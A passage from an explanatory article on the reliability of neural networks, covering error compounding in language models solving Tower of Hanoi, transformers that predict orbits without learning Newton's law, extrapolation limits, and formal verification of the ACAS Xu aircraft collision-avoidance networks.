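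Nearly every model was almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best one in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, whereas LeCun assumed it would stay constant.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so the length of the text did not explain their errors. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text consistently with what came before tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Increasing model size did not fix this, but reasoning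 did. Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after an error-free one. Deleting the history also helped the models that answered directly.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect. If q is the error rate after a clean history and c measures how strongly earlier errors raise the risk of new ones, the error rate at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. The paper does not fit the formula to data, but as an illustration, if q is 0.1%, raising c from 0 to 0.1% increases the expected number of mistakes in 1,023 moves from about 1 to about 1.8.

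The chance of a perfect run stays at 36%, however, because self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, which already rules out a perfect run. It does more damage in tasks where mistakes can be corrected, because it makes another mistake more likely before anyone has fixed the last one.

Sinha and colleagues also turned the compounding argument around. If p is the accuracy of a single step, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

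H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If errors are independent, a system has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Improving from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, although on a test of short questions it would look as if progress had nearly stopped.

They also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add in one answer and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. A model with that error rate would solve ten disks nine times out of ten but almost certainly fail at twenty. This comparison probably overstates how well GPT-5 would do at Hanoi, because numbers can be added in any order and in groups, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the position after the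 previous move.

### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025 a system called MAKER solved the puzzle with twenty disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built it on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not do extended reasoning, and described it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025).

MAKER calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy that needs no memory of anything earlier. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. With two disks, the small one goes from the first peg to the second, the large one goes to the third, and the small one follows it there. This version works for any even number of disks. The model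 returns its move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. No earlier reasoning carries over, so the text never grows long.

The system also discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, then asks the model again. Short answers were wrong about once in 1,000 times, but those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about once in 10. In one long answer, the model misread which disk was on top of a stack, couldn't reconcile its reading with the rules, and repeated itself until it reached the limit. An earlier version had tried to repair badly formatted answers, but these turned out to be more likely to contain reasoning errors.

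Finally, MAKER votes. It keeps asking for the same move until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose there are only two competing answers, and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the rest. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It is less probable by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, because the original contained exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. The right answer therefore wins with probability

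pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If each vote is 99% accurate, a right vote is 99 times as likely as a wrong one, so raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead (k) | Wrong decisions | Average votes per move | Chance of a perfect 20-disk run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.06 | 34% |
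| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |

Raising k from 3 to 4 takes a third more votes and turns probable failure into near-certain success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so with k = 5, a run of thirty disks, which takes more than a billion moves, would still have about an 89% chance of success. GPT-4.1 mini was more than 99% accurate on single moves, and k = 3 was enough for the actual run.

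Voting on whole solutions would not work nearly as well. At 99% accuracy per move, only about one 1,000-move answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, so the system would need a very large number of answers before several correct ones agreed. By voting on each move separately, the system can catch a mistake before the next move depends on it.

Meyerson and colleagues compare this to error correction in ordinary computers, which give exact results even though their memory chips and communication lines occasionally flip a bit. But engineers can usually arrange for bits to fail independently, and it is much harder to be sure that a language model's errors are independent.

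### When the votes share a mistake

The table assumes that votes are independent and equally likely to be right. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict, especially before the system discarded suspect answers. Two earlier trial runs over the same 10,000 positions had suggested the assumption was safe, because no position went wrong in both.

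Move 10,241 took 18 votes. One peg held disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top, and the model repeatedly read that stack upside down. It concluded that disk 13 could go on disk 14, when the right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. The wrong answers gave the same move, but some of the resulting positions had disk 13 at the bottom of the stack and others had it on top. MAKER counts votes together only if they match exactly, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates, which probably helped the right answer pull ahead.

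Voting lowers accuracy on any step where the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time. At p = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and 8% with k = 6. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in the checkers puzzle, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers on each side. They gave the models the best strategy and asked for one move per call, with both models at a low reasoning setting. Most moves were almost always right, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time with twelve or more checkers a side, as did GPT-5.2 at fifteen a side. The method that had completed a million moves of Tower of Hanoi could therefore fail on a checkers puzzle that takes 168 moves.

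The remedy gives the model back a little context. The system first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they disagree, the model forecasts eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it. The system keeps only forecasts that match the moves already made, then holds a vote on the next move. A bad move often leads to an obvious dead end a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. This method took o4-mini from eleven checkers a side to thirteen. It would not catch a mistake that all the first answers shared. Different models went wrong on largely different moves, so a vote among several models may be a better safeguard than many votes from one.

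Such weak spots are hard to predict. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) defines a model's "zero-error horizon" as the largest problem size up to which it gets every case right. When GPT-5.2 had to give only the answer, it got all 15,876 products of two numbers up to 126 right, but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. It also answered that the string 11000, which has two 1s, contains an odd number of them. Sato made the models always choose the most probable token, so repeating a prompt would give the same wrong answer. Two Qwen2.5 models each got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but the smaller one made its first error when the larger factor was just above 33, and the larger one when it was just above 42.

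MAKER also depends on somebody knowing how to divide the task. Each step has to be small enough for the model to get right, and the prompt has to contain everything the step depends on. The Tower of Hanoi meets both conditions because the position and the previous move determine the next one. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version that works out its own subtasks and votes on them. It scored 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on products of two six-digit numbers. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important real problems can be divided this way.

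A few lines of ordinary code could have checked or made every move in the puzzle. Voting is more valuable for steps that no program can check, but it is also much harder to measure how often the model is right on those steps, and the choice of k depends on that rate.

### Long tasks in 2026

No one seems to have published a long Hanoi run by a model from late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from agents, models that use tools to work through a task. This evidence measures something different, because agents have to plan as well as execute, and they can often notice and fix their own mistakes.

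Finishing a long task is still much harder for AI systems than making progress on it. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 of 77 in October. Several middle-ranking models earned substantial partial credit on tasks they did not finish. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a November benchmark of simulated scientific investigations, reports that a strong model solved most of the single questions and short investigations but only 8 of the 14 eight-stage investigations. A scripted program solved 13 of them. If the stages were independent and equally hard, 8 out of 14 would mean about 93% success per stage, although 14 investigations are too few for a precise estimate. When the same model had a Python tool and a clear statement of the possible answers, it ran the same exhaustive search as the scripted program.

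*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. In October, GPT-6 Astra's scores fell to roughly a fifth of their starting level at 13 steps. They declined much less when the model worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, probably because a model that can run its code may find a broken step before building on it.

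## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law

The models that failed at the Tower of Hanoi knew the rule but slipped while carrying it out. With planetary orbits, a model can give accurate answers for a long time without having the rule at all. Astronomy itself went through such a stage. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation,

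F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers tides, falling apples and spacecraft, for which Kepler's ellipses are little help.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits learns Newton's law of gravitation. Their network had 109 million weights and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. For each system it received a list of positions, recorded every week or every six months, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. It learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even 100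 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming the planet stays put.

### Testing for Newton's law

Accurate orbit predictions can't show whether the network uses Newton's law, because Kepler's ellipses give the same positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave it a new task that should be easy for a system that already works with forces. They fine-tuned the network (continued its training on a small set of new examples) to predict the force on a planet. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the other points were poor.

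They then looked for the formula behind such predictions. They fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then applied symbolic regression to its predictions at 1,000 points. In symbolic regression, a program searches many formulas for one that fits a set of numbers. The program could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines, which is more than enough to express Newton's law. They ran the regression five times, each on a different random sample of points. Here m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

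| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles m₁m₂/r². Three of the five don't involve distance, and the last factor in the first formula grows with distance when it should shrink.

When Vafa and colleagues applied the search program to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program returned Newton's law for all five samples, so it did not cause the earlier failure. But the comparison model did not contain the law either. It predicted each force from the two most similar cases it had stored. Passing this test therefore requires accurate forces, which a system can produce without using Newton's formula.

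Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That seems too strong, because all five samples came from a single fine-tuned network with fixed weights. If the network's predictions follow no simple formula, a search through short formulas will fit chance features of each sample and return a different formula each time. The changing formulas are therefore good evidence that the predictions followed no simple law, but they only weakly support the claim that the network was switching between laws.

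Language models trained on text about Newton's law also did badly. Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in mid-2025. They gave each model 450 positions of an orbiting planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. The models' estimates of the force at the other positions were mostly poor.

### Whether fine-tuning erased the evidence

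Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it can destroy what it is meant to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). They fitted only a linear formula to calculate the force from the network's internal values. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

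They traced the damage to narrow data. Every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass, and during fine-tuning the network partly lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, where all the planets orbit one star. It is less convincing for the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues report using a wide range of star masses in that test.

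The readout did not recover Newton's law exactly either. Its average error was 24.5%, and the formula Internò and colleagues fitted to it contained the correct 1/r² term plus an extra one. A readout can also find information that the network never uses, which is why Vafa and colleagues preferred to test behavior. The two results could both be right if the network holds a rough version of the force in a form that it does not readily apply to a new task.

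### Training that did recover the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the network received its coordinates. To an untrained network, coordinate token 3,500 is no closer to token 3,501 than to token 12, so the network has to learn the layout of space from the data. The network that Vafa and colleagues released had still learned this layout poorly, which makes it hard to compute an inverse square of distance. A linear readout of the coordinates had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match.

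Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers plain numbers instead of tokens. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the input positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to predict accurately from slightly wrong inputs.

The network now learned Kepler's description. When it was given 100 positions, a readout recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

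Two positions are enough for a calculation based on force. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet orbits the sun in a circle of radius 1, in units where gravity at that distance produces an acceleration of 1. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one time step of 0.2 ago and is now at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line at the same speed would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987) at the next step. The sun's pull moves it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 inward from there, to (0.9799, 0.1987). Its true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

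This is the clearest case of altered training recovering the force, but every planet orbited the same sun, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass. It also did not output a formula, and the researchers had to know what they were looking for. The network with the longer context learned Kepler's description instead, which was better for predicting orbits because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise.

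Predicting the original network's data didn't require anything beyond Kepler's laws either. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and computed each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Fitting ellipses can therefore predict these orbits perfectly. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where fitting ellipses fails.

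In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar transformer to also predict a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant as the planet speeds up near its star and slows down farther away. Over 128 predicted steps, the average squared position error fell from 1.08 to 0.14, in units of the squared distance between Earth and the Sun. The error fell in all three training runs, though one very bad run seems to account for most of the original error.

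Models that predicted orbits more accurately still had not learned the law. The version that Christou and colleagues found best at predicting force directions, which used different changes to the training, scored 0.54 after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means that every predicted force points in the right direction. The original design scored 0.34. When they doubled the star's mass, the better version's score fell to 0.41, although the true force still pointed straight at the star.

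*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a closer match to a different law, Kepler's third, which relates the size of an orbit to how often the planet goes around but does not give the force. The frequencies in a network's internal values varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, compared with −1.5 in Kepler's law.

### Why a good fit stops at the edge of the data

Rocha and colleagues explain the general problem with a much simpler function, x². Many networks use units that make their output a chain of straight line segments. Suppose one segment joins the correct values at x = 3.5 and x = 4, which are 12.25 and 16. Its formula is 7.5x − 14, so at the midpoint, x = 3.75, it gives 14.125. The true value is 14.0625, so the error is 0.0625.

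For any smooth function f, the error of such a piece is at most

h² × max|f″| / 8,

where h is the width of the piece and f″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the function bends. For x², f″ is always 2, so the largest error is h²/4. Halving the width cuts the error to a quarter, which is why a network can become so accurate where it has plenty of data.

If the data end at x = 4, the network's last piece continues indefinitely, because there are no further examples to fit a bend to. At x = 10, the piece above gives 7.5 × 10 − 14 = 61, but the right answer is 100. Using narrower pieces would reduce this error only slightly.

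| Width of the last piece | Largest error on the piece | Its value at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 61 |
| 0.25 | 0.0156 | 62.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 63.7 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 64 |

Even with a perfect fit up to x = 4, the extended line would be off by 36 at x = 10. More data from the same range can't fix this, because the line already has the right slope at x = 4 and the curve keeps getting steeper.

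Networks with smoother units fail in other ways. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with GELU units, which are common in transformers, to fit x² for x between −3 and 3. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. With sigmoid units, whose output has upper and lower limits, the prediction levels off. The predictions of some larger networks drift toward a constant close to the best single guess for the training data, and this error may be harder to notice than a very wrong number.

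The same kind of network can also extrapolate perfectly. The function |x|, which removes a minus sign, consists of two straight lines that meet at 0, so a network made of straight pieces and trained on both sides of 0 can learn it and stay correct at any distance from 0. Rocha and colleagues treat this as a control experiment because the network succeeds when its pieces have the same form as the target.

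### Exactness at inference

Rocha and colleagues derive a criterion from such cases, which they call "exactness at inference". A system generalizes outside its training data only if the representation it uses to answer is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data, meaning that their parts and operations correspond on every valid input. A program that multiplies x by itself meets the criterion for x², apart from rounding, but an approximation made of a million straight pieces does not, however small its error is within the data.

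The criterion applies only when the system answers, so a developer can still use a neural network to search for a formula and then run the formula alone.

Being exact is also different from being discrete, meaning limited to separate values such as yes and no. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and a bus is late 50% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The chance that it is late is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. This answer is on a continuous scale, but it follows exactly from the numbers given. A spam filter's yes-or-no answer is discrete, but it is still an approximation if a network learned the boundary between spam and other mail from examples.

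One system can be exact in one respect and approximate in another. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on an inverse-square function, the form of Newton's law of gravitation. They built in the calculation of distance from the center, so direction could not affect the answer, but the networks had to learn how the value changes with distance. The error was 0.046 for directions missing from the training data and 4.88 for missing distances. Ordinary networks had an error of 2.42 at those distances, so building in one part of the rule did not help with the other.

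### Confidence far from the data

A user might accept wrong answers far from the training data if the system gave a warning. A common way to produce a warning is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and distrust the answer when they disagree. Rocha and colleagues tested this on the function sin(x² + y²), whose value depends only on a point's distance from the origin. They trained the networks on points at distances from 1 to 2.2 and tested them on points from 2.2 to 4.

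The sine repeats each time x² + y² grows by 2π, or about 6.28. At a distance of 2.83, x² + y² is 8, which gives the same sine as 8 − 6.28 = 1.72, a value inside the training range. Anyone who knew the function repeats could therefore work out the sine at this distant point from the training data. The same was true of 56.3% of the distant test points.

On those points, the exact formula was right to within rounding error. The six networks in the ensemble had an average error of 4.43, although the true value always lies between −1 and 1. Their disagreement was less than a quarter of their error, so it understated how wrong they were. Networks of the same kind tend to extrapolate in similar directions, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

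Measuring distance from the training data produced a warning, but Rocha and colleagues count it as false for the 56.3%, because the data and the rule together determine the answer. That is a fair judgment about the question, but the warning was correct for anyone relying on the networks, which were wrong on those points too. Distance is a fairly good guide to when to distrust a fitted model, but it does not show whether a better method could answer.

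### Whether a useful model needs the law

A model can be very useful without containing the law. Liu points out that people can judge where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations. A network that predicts familiar orbits accurately is useful in the same way, as long as its users apply it only to those orbits.

Weather forecasting is a harder test because weather records keep being broken. Physics-based forecasts solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts that give probabilities instead of a single value. The AI models clearly beat the leading European physics-based system on heat extremes over land, including records, in every region and at every forecast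 length considered. An earlier study had taken weak forecasts of record-breaking extremes as evidence that AI models are structurally unable to extrapolate, according to *Beyond the record* (2026).

This does not make the AI models exact. A new record may be only slightly beyond the old one, and in the x² example the extended piece is off by just 0.06 at 4.1. The physics-based system is an approximation too. It divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses simplified formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the grid, so the comparison shows which of two approximations was more accurate.

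Physical laws are approximations as well. Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², is about 0.75% too low at a tenth of the speed of light and gives less than a third of the right value at nine-tenths. His law of gravitation does not fully account for the orbit of Mercury, yet it extrapolated well enough for astronomers to work out in 1846 where to look for Neptune, a planet nobody had yet identified.

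This is a problem for the criterion if "generalizes" means giving answers that are good enough. If it means being exactly right on every input, the criterion is much safer but close to true by definition. Rocha and colleagues say that the criterion is not a theorem, and that "equivalence" means equivalence to the mechanism as the problem presents it. That mechanism is known in a simulation because someone programmed it, but in nature people have only their best theory so far. The criterion is more useful as advice to check whether a model has the right form before trusting it far from its data.

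An exact formula can also have the wrong form. Rocha and colleagues' search program recovered sin(x² + y²) when sine was among its building blocks. When they removed sine, it returned a wrong formula without any warning. A user could have suspected a problem from the remaining error on the training data, but only if they knew how small that error should have been.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) is a benchmark in which language-model agents investigate invented worlds. In one world, gravity weakened in proportion to 1/r, and a constant force pushed everything north. The agent found the 1/r law, estimated its strength and wrote a program to apply it, but missed the northward force. Although the program follows its formula exactly, a planet that starts at rest will drift farther from its predicted position over time.

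## Aircraft collision avoidance: a network in place of a table

There was a known law for the orbit networks to find, but no short formula determines which way a drone should turn when another aircraft approaches. The exact method is therefore a table of advice that engineers compute in advance. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses such a table. Once a second it gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" calls for no turn, and the other four call for a left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second ("weak") or 3 degrees per second ("strong").

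Seven inputs determine the advisory. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The sixth is the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The seventh is the previous advisory, which helps keep the advice consistent. For every combination of inputs on a grid, a computer calculates a score for each advisory, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts. In flight, the system rounds the inputs to the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the best score.

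In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen describe a prototype of this table with 120 million grid points. With five scores at each point, it holds 600 million numbers and needs more than 2 gigabytes. They estimate that older avionics computers could handle about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. So they trained neural networks to approximate the scores. Their final version uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Together the networks need about 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size.

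Small errors in the scores can matter, because the two best advisories often score almost the same. During training, the researchers more heavily penalized errors that favored the wrong advisory. In the single large network they trained first, this raised agreement with the table's turn advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%. In 10 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the final 45 networks were as safe on average as the table. They led to 1.451 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters and the table to 1.472, a difference small enough to be chance.

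The networks remained a research prototype, however. The certified system uses tables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). The system's standard, from the American aviation standards body RTCA (2020), is 1,935 pages long. The networks have become one of the most popular test cases for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification (a formal statement of what it should do) on every input covered.

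### Proving a property for every input

One desirable property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and flying toward the aircraft. Distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can test every such situation. The program Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) searches for an input that violates the property. If the search rules out every possibility, the property holds in all such situations.

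The networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit passes a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so it has two linear cases, active and inactive. Once the case of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by delaying the choice between cases for as long as it can.

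Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, x, and two units. The first unit receives x and the second receives −x. Each unit changes negative values to 0, and the network adds the two outputs. An input of 3 gives 3 + 0 and an input of −3 gives 0 + 3, so the network computes the absolute value of x. Katz and colleagues then ask whether an input from 0 to 1 can produce an output from 0.5 to 1.

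1. Reluplex sets every quantity to 0. The output is then too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. The output has to equal the sum of what the two units return, so it raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule. Reluplex raises the unit's input to 0.5, and x with it.
4. The second unit now receives −0.5 and returns 0, as it should. Every condition holds, so x = 0.5 is an answer.

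Reluplex found this answer without splitting into cases, but a proof usually requires some splits. Suppose the property is that inputs from −1 to 1 always give an output below 1.1. Reluplex looks for an input that gives 1.1 or more, and its repairs keep failing, so it splits on the first unit. If that unit is active, x is at least 0. The second unit must then be inactive, so no further split is needed, and the output is x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows an output of 1.1 or more, so the two cases together prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs from −1 to 1.

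On the aircraft networks, Reluplex split on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split narrowed the possible values of other units, and splitting on about 10% of them often settled the rest. When a choice led to a contradiction, the program backtracked and tried another. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially on the hardest networks.

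### What the proofs covered

They tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
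| Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| Four more, each giving the right advisory for one region | 1 each | Proved |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory. For those violations, the specification was too strict. The violation after "weak left" was a real fault, since the network's advisory differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex took about 11 hours to find the violation and about 110 hours to work through the first property in the table.

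These proofs cover single decisions, and a correct decision can come too late. The property about an approaching intruder applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and both are flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, and a near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision will happen even if the network satisfies the property.

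### From one decision to a whole encounter

Safety in the air depends on the result of many decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the aircraft and the networks were safe together. To make the task easy for the system, they assumed that sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight ahead at a constant speed.

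The researchers worked backward from the near-collisions. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that led there. If not, they discarded that history as impossible. Otherwise they went back another second and repeated the check. The system starts to give advice when the aircraft are 60,760 feet apart, so a history that reached back beyond that distance was a complete encounter ending in a near-collision. The system would have been safe if every history had been ruled out before then.

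Bak and Tran rounded each situation to a grid before passing it to the networks, which made the possible inputs finite in number, so they could run the networks on all of them. They took the idea from *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), which rounds inputs to the grid points of the original table and runs the network on each one. A proof by this method applies only to the system with rounding. Bak and Tran replayed the failures they found on the original networks without rounding to check that they were genuine.

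The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. In one, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second came up behind an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. The networks advised right turns for almost a minute, and following that advice turned the slower aircraft through nearly 90 degrees and brought it within 254 feet of the intruder.

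Another encounter lasted 159 seconds. Near the end, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. At that point the angle giving the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near-collision. The two angles are at opposite ends of the networks' input range, and nothing in the networks' design makes them respond the same way to both.

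None of the ten properties applied to the slow aircraft with the intruder behind it. The danger came from the whole series of turns, so it would also be hard to rule the encounter out with a property about single decisions. A weak right turn changes the heading by only 1.5 degrees per second and may be good advice in a similar situation.

Random simulation also did poorly at finding unsafe encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and found about 17 unsafe ones per batch. In all of these, the network-controlled aircraft flew at 452 feet per second or less, whereas the backward search found an unsafe case at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch.

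Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues report a more favorable result for five of the same networks in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. They proved that the aircraft stayed safe in ten chosen encounters at equal altitude, allowing for uncertainty in the starting positions. The two results are compatible because these encounters cover a small part of the operating range. Bak and Tran also proved that the system, with rounding, was safe in a restricted range, where its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second.

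### How the table fared

Bak and Tran did not run their analysis on the original table, so it may or may not share these failures. In the noisy simulations, the table had about as many near-collisions as the networks. A table returns exactly what its designers stored, but the stored advice comes from a simplified model of how aircraft move and a compromise between safety and avoiding false alarms.

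The best evidence about the table concerns single decisions. Boniol and colleagues found an exact way to shrink five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table has nearly 90 million entries and takes up 944 megabytes. They encoded each situation as a string of 30 bits, which a binary decision diagram checks one at a time until it reaches an advisory. Large regions of the table contain the same advisory, so many sequences of bits lead to the same remaining checks, which the diagram stores only once. The finished diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each. The researchers proved that the resulting program gives the same advice as the tables by comparing them at every entry.

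To check a property, they combine the diagram with a second one that describes the situations the property covers, and look for any that lead to a forbidden advisory. The table satisfies the rule that one network had broken after "weak left", and also the rule against strong turns in the case where Reluplex had run out of time.

Boniol and colleagues also report that four of the ten properties fail on at least one table, and ask whether the table or the property should be treated as correct. The conflict with the Reluplex results is smaller than it appears. Two of the four properties fail only for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues had not tested. The other two concern scores, which the diagrams leave out, so the check presumably used a different version of the tables.

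Boniol and colleagues compared the advisories of five of the 45 networks with the tables, and the results are more worrying. The networks agreed in 92% to 99% of situations where the table said "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it called for a turn. Some of this gap may come from a change in the tables, because the networks were trained on a smaller prototype, and Julian and colleagues had found much better agreement with that version. Even so, the networks are least accurate in the situations the system exists to handle.

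One proposed fix keeps the network and adds a "safety net", which stores parts of the table for situations where the network is unreliable. Boniol and colleagues cite an estimate that the safety net would take at least 65 megabytes, many times the size of their exact diagrams. The approximation therefore no longer seems necessary for a single intruder. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one, which the diagrams cannot yet do.

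### Why test flights are not enough

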